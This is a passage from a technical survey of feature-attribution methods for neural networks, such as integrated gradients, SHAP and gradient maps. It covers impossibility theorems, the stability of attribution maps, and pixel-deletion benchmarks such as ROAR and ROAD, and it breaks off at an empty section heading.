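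Adversarial training made gradient and IG maps sparser and more stable to noise added to the image, and the blur made them more stable still. A second measure, where lower is better, compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Adversarial training made this measure worse. For IG on pictures of clothing, it rose from 7.26 to 9.19, and the blur lowered it to 8.56. In the paper's main results, the blurred networks beat plain adversarial training in all six comparisons but never beat ordinary training.

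On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% when the blur was added.

In a study with 65 graduate students, the maps from the blurred networks got the highest ratings. When asked whether the map made them trust the classification, the students gave an average of 3.14 out of 5 for these networks and 2.02 for the ordinary ones. But the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on the study's datasets, so the steadier maps increased trust in the less accurate networks.

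In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) have the narrower aim of training a network so that its highest-scoring features keep their places in the ranking, since those are the ones people look at.

### Faithful maps of unstable networks

Ghorbani and colleagues raise the main objection to their own findings, which is that the network itself is fragile and the map shows this accurately. After the input is altered, the gradient correctly measures the slopes at the new input. The slope of |x|, for example, is −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, so a method that reported the same slope on both sides would be wrong.

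Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that the stability of explanations depends on the stability of the model. A stable model therefore gives stable explanations with no loss of faithfulness, while smoothing may make the explanations of other models less faithful. The smoothing procedure in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) slightly lowered some methods' scores on standard faithfulness tests, although it raised them on noise-tolerant versions that the paper itself introduced. There is also a proof that no attribution method can always be both stable and a good guide to how to change an input.

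*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues instead that looking for stable explanations should help to find faithful ones. A theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) partly supports this. If an explanation changes much more than the model's output does, it must have high infidelity at some nearby input, where infidelity measures how poorly the scores predict the effect of changing the input.

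The two sides disagree less than they seem to. At x = 0.01, the slope of |x| predicts that lowering x by 0.02 will lower the output by 0.02, but the output is 0.01 both before and after. The gradient is exact for steps smaller than 0.01, which don't reach the kink at 0. Instability therefore counts against a gradient map only if the user wants to know about input changes large enough to cross a kink.

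Some experiments isolate the method's effect on the maps. *SAM* (2020) reran Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a mask over the image, with different random seeds but the same image and network, so any difference between the maps came from the method. Even so, networks trained to resist small alterations gave more consistent maps. DeepLIFT's different attributions for the equivalent networks f and g also come from the method alone.

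The image manipulations can't show that gradient maps are wrong, because the network's slopes changed along with the maps. This argument is weaker for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, because their maps don't measure those slopes.

Retraining can't settle the matter either. Two trained networks usually compute different functions, so faithful maps of them should differ, and Woerl and colleagues say their results don't mean that any of the methods is bad. They worry more about researchers who, for example, train a classifier on tissue samples to learn which visual features predict how a disease will develop. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many that perform equally well. A feature that stands out in one network's map and disappears after retraining is weak evidence about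 the disease, even if the first network relied on it.

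## What attributions cannot reveal about changes to the input

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires an attribution of 1 for x in both cases, because x is the only feature. But at the input, f has a slope of 1, while g, which peaked at x = 0.75, has a slope of −1. If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, a slightly higher income would help the applicant under f and hurt under g, and nobody could tell which from the attribution.

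*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) proved that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP.

### A choice between two sets of models

They treat a question about a model as a choice between two sets of models. For example, set A could contain all models whose output rises when x increases slightly, and set B all those whose output falls. A user who sees only the attributions applies some rule, which may involve chance, to decide which set the model belongs to. The true positive rate is the lowest probability, across all models in A, that the rule picks A, and the true negative rate is the lowest probability, across all models in B, that it picks B.

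Someone who ignores the attributions and picks A 70% of the time has rates of 0.7 and 0.3. A guesser's two rates add up to 1 whatever the percentage.

The functions f and g show why a complete method can't guarantee better results than guessing. Both get a score of 1, so any rule based on the score picks A with the same probability p for both. The true positive rate is at most p because f belongs to A, and the true negative rate is at most 1 − p because g belongs to B. The two rates add up to at most 1, which is the total that guessing achieves.

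The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the question must be local: it must concern the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input that leaves room for the function to change elsewhere. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood doesn't determine its behaviour outside. Neural networks easily meet this second condition, because a network can have any slope near the input and then bend further away so that its total change matches another network's.

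The argument also applies to models with many features. In a model that adds up one function per feature, IG and SHAP both score each feature by the change in its own function. Replacing f with g for one feature therefore reverses a slope without changing any score.

A score of zero is just as ambiguous. The function 4x(1 − x) outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, IG gives x a score of zero, although the slope at the input is −4. *Null importance* (2026) proves that IG satisfies the dummy axiom, which guarantees a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on, but a score of zero does not imply that the function ignores the feature.

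### How small a change the gradient can predict

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient doesn't satisfy completeness. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it gives the right answer for small enough changes.

How small the change must be depends on how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of x, a slope of size s keeps its sign for a distance of at least s/β. The slope of g changes at a rate of 4, so the slope of −1 at the input keeps its sign for a distance of 1/4, which is the distance back to the peak. A user who doesn't know β can't name a safe distance. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps at every kink, so the user needs to know the distance to the nearest kink.

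Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended this reasoning to other kinds of explanation. They consider a user who knows the model's function class and its output for one input. They call an explanation informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the user couldn't rule out without it. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a few patterns in a tiny region is enough.

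The gradient is not informative about how changing the input affects the output if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness. The proof relies on changing the function in a tiny region around the input, which can give it any allowed slope there without affecting its output on a sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

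SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over a much wider area, but it is also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP scores for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs on a finite sample with tiny boxes that avoid all those shared values. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Explaining any finite number of additional inputs doesn't help in the unrestricted classes.

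These results concern what a user can exclude with certainty. Ordinary training may rarely produce the functions that the proofs rely on, and Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for future work. Their proofs also cover only tabular data. They accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they want explanations to come with further information, such as how complex or stable the model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for counterfactual explanations, which show a person an altered input that would have received a different decision. Such an explanation is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function and nothing guarantees that the explanation is stable.

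### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often a real user would go wrong, but a small calculation gives a rough estimate for one kind of model.

Suppose a model computes ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the input is x = 1. If the baseline is a set of values with mean 0 and variance 1, the model's average output over the baseline is b, so the score for x is (a + b) − b = a. The slope at the input is a + 2b, which has the opposite sign from the score in about 35% of cases. With a single baseline of 0, the score is a + b, and the share falls to about 10%. Scores can therefore carry information about whether the output rises or falls when the input changes slightly, but how much depends on the kind of model and on the baseline.

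Some sign errors come from misreading the score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs x₁ − x₂² for a person with the features (16, 4). The slope for x₂ is −8, so slightly raising x₂ lowers the output. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13 and the Shapley value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12, even though the person and the model are the same.

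Both scores are correct as contributions. In the first population, this person's x₂ is above the average of 3.5 and lowers the output compared with other people's. In the second, it is below the average of 5 and raises the output. Dividing each score by the person's difference from the average gives −3/0.5 = −6 and 12/(−1) = −12, which both have the same sign as the true slope. The same division turns an IG score into the average slope along the path, but it can't distinguish f from g, because both have an average slope of 1 and differ only in their slopes at the input.

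*VARSHAP* (2025) proposes replacing SHAP with a method that uses only the model's behaviour near the input, because SHAP depends on distant data.

### Slopes and contributions in one map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found a conflict between completeness and weak dependence, another property that seems reasonable. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so around almost every input there is a region where the output equals w · x + b. Weak dependence requires the saliency map to be the same for every input in that region. The gradient satisfies this requirement because it is w throughout the region.

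If the scores must add up to the output's change from the baseline, they can't stay fixed throughout the region, because the output varies there and so does its change from the baseline.

They proved the conflict for a much looser kind of completeness, which only requires that some formula can recover the output from the map and the input. With D features, a linear region has D weights and one bias, but a map has only D numbers. If the map varies continuously with the weights and biases, two regions with different weights and biases must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover both outputs from it. Without continuity, a method could encode two numbers in one by alternating their digits. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

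Their example of the effect on IG uses a function that jumps abruptly to zero in places, which no ReLU network can do. The following continuous function gives the same scores:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x₂ − 1)

When both features are above 1, this simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | Gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
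| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

At all three inputs, a small change in x₁ affects the output three times as much as the same change in x₂. But IG ranks x₂ first at the first input, ties the two at the second and ranks x₁ first at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, and it is if the reader expects the scores to predict the effect of changes. The scores make sense as a division of the output, because x₂ had the steeper slope for the first two thirds of the way to (1.5, 1.5).

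Their solution was to give scores to the biases as well:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

Here b lists all the biases in a ReLU network, and ∇_b f is the gradient of the output with respect to them. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where gradient × input gives x a score of 0, the entire output of 1 is attributed to the bias outside the ReLU. This full set of scores satisfies both properties, but it is no longer a map of the input. When Srinivas and Fleuret combine the scores into a single heatmap, called FullGrad, the conflict between the two properties returns, as they acknowledge.

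### Advice that has to jump

A rejected applicant wants recourse, a way to change the decision by changing the input, and similar applicants shouldn't get wildly different advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always meet both demands. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a limited change to the input could give the user a good enough result, the attribution points in a direction that achieves it. They call a method robust if its attributions change continuously with the input.

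The core of the proof can be shown with just f(x) = x². Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 0.25 and can move x by at most 1. If x is above 0.375, only moving right works, so the attribution must be positive. If x is below −0.375, only moving left works, so it must be negative. Between these points, both directions work, but a continuous attribution must pass through zero somewhere, and at that point it doesn't indicate either direction.

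They illustrate this with a model that checks profile pictures. It squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts pictures with enough contrast. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and IG maps were zero everywhere, although darkening the background would have helped. A picture with equal averages is like x = 0 in the example of x². Making the background either lighter or darker would increase the contrast, but the slope is zero for every pixel.

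The paper's counterexample for IG is less convincing. It uses f(x) = exp(−x²), a baseline of 0 and a user who wants to lower the output. The IG score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of zero. The paper interprets the negative score at x = 1 as advice to move left, which would raise the output. But the score only means that the output is lower at x = 1 than at x = 0. Dividing the score by x, the signed distance from the baseline, gives an average slope that is negative at x = 1 and positive at x = −1. Both slopes correctly indicate that moving away from zero lowers the output. The difficulty at x = 0 remains, as the theorem implies.

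Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, since users want recourse. They also suggest showing all the directions that provide recourse, because this set can change gradually even where a single recommendation would have to change abruptly. Pointing to the nearest accepted input provides both robustness and recourse if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set. Few neural networks are likely to have a convex set of accepted inputs.

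When two features are near duplicates, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, so their attributions can rank the two in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models and also place one feature above the other. The proof checker Lean has verified the basic proof.

### One approximation per neighbourhood

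Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why methods disagree so often. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the network, but over different sets of altered inputs:

| Method | Altered inputs |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the input plus vanishingly small noise |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | the input plus Gaussian noise |
| Gradient × input | the input multiplied by a factor just below 1 |
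| IG with a baseline of zero | the input multiplied by factors from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion | the input with features switched one at a time |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | the input with random sets of features set to zero |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous noise, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

A linear model that fits a network well over one set of altered inputs must fit it badly over some other set, unless the network is linear. Han and colleagues call this a no free lunch theorem. They prove it by finding an input where the linear model fits poorly and constructing a set that contains it. That set may include inputs nobody cares about, so the theorem doesn't show that a linear model that fits well over one useful set must fit badly over another.

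Their experiments show such a conflict. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method ranked least important, which should hardly affect the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, IG, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

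Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by checking whether each one recovers the weights of a linear model. For continuous data, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad over IG, whose scores for a linear model are the weights multiplied by the input. The researchers note that IG would pass without this multiplication. But the test is appropriate only if the user wants the weights rather than each feature's contribution to the output.

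### Does the theorem count against integrated gradients?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns worst cases, and a trained network need not behave like g. In a linear model, IG scores and the distances from the baseline reveal every slope exactly. But the theorem relies on the output changing far from the input and behaving differently nearby, and this is often true of image classifiers. The IG scores for the fireboat photograph, for example, add up to nearly 1, yet making the picture slightly darker would hardly affect the output.

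A better objection is that the inventors of IG designed it to divide up a difference between two outputs, not to predict what happens next. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it this way when someone runs a forecasting system twice with different inputs, as banks do in stress tests. The earlier inputs serve as the baseline and the later ones as the input, and IG divides the change in the forecast among the inputs that changed. Both endpoints are real inputs, and the user wants to explain a change that has already happened, so the slope at the later point doesn't matter.

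This objection is a valid defence of the method, but not of the way many people use it. People who ask whether a model relies on a suspicious cue, or what an applicant should do differently, are asking how the output would change if the input changed. Even when a feature is reset to its baseline value, IG directly gives the effect only if the input differs from the baseline in that feature alone or if the features don't interact. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes ½ to each feature, but setting either one to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

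Switching to another method that satisfies the same axioms is unlikely to help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the standard axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions, and questions whether they are the right starting point.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to bring IG closer to the effects of interventions by adding a known causal graph, which records which features influence which others. This matters when changing one feature in the real world would also change others. On synthetic data, the method matched the true causal effects better than its competitors and used a fraction of the computation that causal Shapley values need. However, it can't remove the ambiguity between f and g, because they have only one feature and so there is no graph to add.

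### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model directly. To find out whether raising or lowering a feature would help, a user can sample inputs near the original, some with the feature raised and others with it lowered, and compare the average outputs. With enough samples the answer becomes reliable, unless the effect is too small to detect.

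A standard statistical bound shows how many runs this could take. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the average of 1,060 random runs is within 0.05 of the true average with a probability of about 99%. Comparing two averages takes 2,120 runs per feature, or 21,200 for ten features, which takes little compute for a credit model. A photograph with 150,528 colour values would need about 320 million runs, while IG usually needs at most a few hundred gradients. Testing a few regions or a single suspected cue is therefore more practical for images.

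The user also has to decide what counts as a realistic change. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses an image-editing model to change one property of a picture step by step, and measures how strongly the classifier's output responds. People can check the edited pictures to see whether the right property changed, and the paper includes cases where the editing failed. The method can test a property that the classifier never learned to use, but someone has to name the property first. They can use a saliency map to find properties to test, even if the map can't predict the result.

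## Deleting the highlighted pixels

Researchers also test saliency maps by changing inputs. If a map has found the pixels that produced a score, deleting them should lower the score sharply, while deleting the lowest-ranked pixels should hardly affect it. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes the two usual versions of this test, deletion and insertion, as widely adopted.

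### From a ranking to a score

In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces the top few with a fill value such as black, and runs the network again. It repeats this down the ranking until every pixel is replaced. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's output, so a low score means the output fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is better.

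For example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 5 at (1, 3). IG with a baseline of zero gives (2, 3), so the program sets x₂ to zero first, and the output goes from 5 to 2 to 0. The gradient is (2, 1), so the program sets x₁ to zero first, and the output goes from 5 to 3 to 0. IG scores better because its curve is lower.

Myana and colleagues point out that deletion scores depend only on the order of the features and ignore the size of their attributions, so attributions of (2, 3) and (2, 3000) get the same score. A deletion test therefore can't check completeness.

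### What replaces a deleted pixel

IG won in the example because the program replaced deleted features with zeros. Suppose it instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature. Then x₁ can move the output by up to 2 and x₂ by at most 1, so deleting features in the gradient's order changes the output faster. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear models in general, IG and gradient × input are optimal if the fill is zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if it is uniform noise. Even on the same model, the test therefore favors methods that measure contributions when the fill is zero and methods that measure slopes when it is noise.

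Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that the ranking of saliency methods depended on the fill colour and the order of deletion. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input did best with the average colour as the fill, and SHAP did best with random colours. They also deleted the least relevant pixels first, a test in which a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. Gradient × input then came last with both fills, and an edge detector, which ignores the network, was among the best. The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to evenly coloured areas, and painting those areas in the average colour removes little information.

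The ranking also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the test ranks the methods in the same order for every image and 0 if the order is random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when they excluded the edge detector. The method with the best average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image. They studied only one network and present the result as a warning rather than a general law.

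### Retraining on the damaged images

Images with deleted pixels look unlike the training data, whatever values replace those pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the model's output may fall for that reason alone, though they thought this was less of a concern for linear and logistic models.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to remove this problem by using ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If a map is good, the new networks should be inaccurate. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species).

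When 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, the accuracy of a network trained on intact ImageNet photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, so most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar to it.

These are the accuracies of the retrained networks, in percent, after deletion of 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for a saliency method:

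| Ranking used for deletion | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| IG | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad of the gradient | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad of IG | 29.4 | 27.8 | 14.9 |
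| Squared SmoothGrad of guided backpropagation | 15.5 | 25.0 | 5.2 |

The gradient, IG and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better on all three datasets with 10% of pixels deleted. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help the gradient or IG. On Food 101, networks trained without the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest were still 83.1% accurate.

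The signs of the scores partly explain this. The program deleted pixels in order from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last 10% had the most negative scores, which can be large in magnitude. A pixel that counts strongly against a class is also informative, and a retrained network can use it. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, all three methods did slightly better than random.

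Squaring alone doesn't account for the very large gains in the last three rows, where the program squared the scores of 15 noisy copies and then averaged them. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores across noisy copies, did about as well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to delete whole objects, but they didn't establish why.

### What retraining hides

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the label depends on whether x₁ is positive, and the network outputs x₁. With a baseline of zero, IG correctly gives all the credit to x₁. But if someone deletes x₁ and retrains, the new network learns to use x₂ and its accuracy doesn't change. The accuracy would also stay the same if a wrong map ranked x₂ first and x₂ were deleted instead.

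Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and recommend deleting several different shares of the features, then looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy is gone. They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. With retraining, the worst possible ranking, which put those four last, caused no loss of accuracy until 75% of the features were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. But a sudden fall shows only that the data contained copies. It doesn't show which copy the original network used.

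This affects ordinary images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly identical. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were deleted, whether IG or guided backpropagation was used to choose them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did badly in ROAR, and concluded that satisfying axioms doesn't ensure that a method highlights the features that contribute most. That may be true, but redundant pixels could also explain IG's poor result.

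A map that doesn't depend on the network can even get a better ROAR score than a faithful one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with an example in which the features x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and the label is x₁. If a badly trained network relies on x₂, a faithful map ranks x₂ first. Deleting x₂ leaves x₁, so a retrained network is always right. If a map instead ranks x₁ first for every network, deleting x₁ leaves the retrained network to guess, so that map scores better.

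Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wanted to test the same network that the attributions describe. They argue that the cause of a fall in the original network's score is clear, because replacing the features produced it. But they worry that a network's response to inputs it never learned about depends on things like the random seed. For example, suppose BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A program deletes the word by replacing it with a mask symbol, so every test compares BERT's prediction for the word with its response to a symbol that never appeared in this training.

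They therefore trained the network from the start on normal texts and on copies with random words hidden. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Many of the deletion results also fell. Deleting word sets found by random search reduced confidence by up to 24 points less than it did in ordinary networks, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the results for those networks.

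Even with this training, IG did poorly. On a dataset of sentence pairs, deleting the words it ranked highest cut the network's confidence by 43 points, compared with 75 for LIME and 85 for random search. Random search has an unfair advantage, though, because it tries many sets of words and keeps the one that does best in the test.

### The shape of the hole

A deleted region can itself reveal the correct answer. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good map highlights the object. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

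Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described this leak with mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask that marks the deleted pixels, and x′ is the damaged image. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information the image gives about the class when the mask is already known. If all the deleted pixels have the same colour, a network can recover the mask from the image. The last term is then zero, so all the information the mask contains about the class counts in the result.

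The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on masks made from a SmoothGrad version of IG, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Rong and colleagues replaced the fixed colour with a fill that is harder to recognise. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. The correlation between the rankings from deleting the most relevant pixels first and from deleting the least relevant first rose from −0.01 with the fixed colour to 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the ranking, so they dropped it, which cut computing time by about 99%. They call the test ROAD, short for "remove and debias".

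The SmoothGrad version of IG ranked first among four IG variants with the new fill, although it had ranked last with the fixed colour when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. Squared SmoothGrad, which had done very well in ROAR on larger photographs, ranked below plain IG.

ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song and colleagues blurred the maps before ranking the pixels, which can't add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. It may bring out information that noise had obscured, but that can't explain the group's results with random masks. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained after random deletion of 90% of the pixels were 62% accurate. When a single random rectangle covered 90% of the image instead, accuracy was 5%. The rectangle contains no information about the network,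 yet it scored about as well as the squared methods did on Birdsnap. This makes it doubtful that the squared methods succeeded in ROAR because their maps contained more information about the network.

### Opposite winners

Deletion tests can also contradict the weight randomisation test. In experiments by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation and LRP did badly under randomisation but well in a deletion test that replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies.

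That deletion test favours smooth maps that mark the main object, because blurring the object damages the prediction even if the map would look the same for another class. Gradient maps often have positive and negative scores side by side, which tend to cancel out when averaged over a patch. The same noise helps gradient maps in the randomisation test.

A method that outlined the main object in every photograph without using the network would probably do well in a deletion test, so good deletion results don't prove that a map came from the network's computation. This method would fail the randomisation test because its map wouldn't change when the network was randomised. But passing the randomisation test doesn't prove that a map highlights the right pixels, because fresh random noise passes it and would do no better than chance in a deletion test.

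Binder and colleagues consider deletion closer to practical use because it tests the trained network, whereas nobody would deploy one with random layers. They accept that deletion creates implausible images and that its results depend on how the images are altered. In ROAR, for example, guided backpropagation did better on ImageNet than both the gradient and IG when 10% or 30% of the pixels were deleted, but worse than both when 90% were deleted.

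### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use deletion and insertion, often with different fills. When Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 saliency methods on ResNet-50 with 11 fills, the deletion ranking changed considerably from one fill to another. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues think a high insertion score mainly reflects how quickly a map restores a familiar-looking image.

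Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image familiar to the network. Generating a realistic fill doesn't solve the problem either. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a deletion test should remove the snow, but an image generator may fill the hole with more snow. Picard and colleagues proposed a fill designed for each network, which improved the trade-off but didn't eliminate it.

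IG usually ranks in the lower half when the comparison includes methods that cover parts of the image. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, and ranked them by insertion score minus deletion score. IG came seventh with 0.374, ahead of a SHAP variant and the plain gradient. Their own method, Ra-NEM, came first with 0.494, but they had trained it to do well on the insertion and deletion curves, so its first place mainly shows that the training worked. Its good results on separate measures of stability and dependence on the weights are better evidence for it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also measures faithfulness as insertion minus deletion.

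Some papers add tests designed to avoid known faults. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports ROAD because the shape of the deleted region can leak information, and its new IG variant had the best overall ROAD score on all three classifiers. But more tests don't guarantee a clear winner. In one comparison of two approaches on about 1,480 inputs, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) detected no difference in deletion scores. One approach did better on insertion, and the other did better on two measures of overlap with the marked object.

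Sarpong and Commey say that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. Some even measure it by completeness, which IG satisfies by design.

Small differences between methods therefore mean little. On one network, Møller and colleagues measured 0.138 for IG when they filled the deleted pixels with noise and 0.191 when they filled them with zeros, a 38% increase even though the maps were the same. Myana and colleagues' variant led by only 0.44% on average, and its scores for individual images overlapped substantially with those of the strongest competitor.

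## Planted cues, medical images and conflicting maps

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows in advance what a network relies on in an ordinary photograph. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data and making sure that the network uses it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* showed that complete and linear methods can mislead in the worst case, while tests with planted cues show how maps perform on actual trained networks.

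### Cues a network has to use

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random positive or negative ones. They altered the photographs labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting the colours. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a network that is right more than 95% of the time on new photographs must be using it.

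They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them passed 95%. They then measured the share of each map's total absolute attribution that fell inside the altered region. This share should be close to 100%. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, but not IG. SHAP did best, averaging 69%. Random scores would have reached about 40%, since the altered region covered 40% of the image on average.

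This measure is somewhat strict, because faint scores spread over the rest of the image can add up to a large share even if the brightest pixels are all in the right place. But other results don't depend on reaching 100%. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it must have relied on the cue more and more, yet only SHAP maps of watermarks showed this increase clearly and consistently. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

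The methods often highlighted the watermark's location more easily when the watermark was present than when it was missing. If watermarks appear only on positive examples, a network can label a photograph negative because the corner has no watermark, and a correct map should then highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore expected the same region to stand out for both classes.

Researchers can easily get the expected answer wrong in such experiments. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) found that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that don't matter. Its benchmark included networks trained to recognise backgrounds, with foreground objects that also predicted the label. Zhou and colleagues object that such a network could ignore the objects completely, so a map that leaves them out may be correct.

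### Testers who ignored the maps

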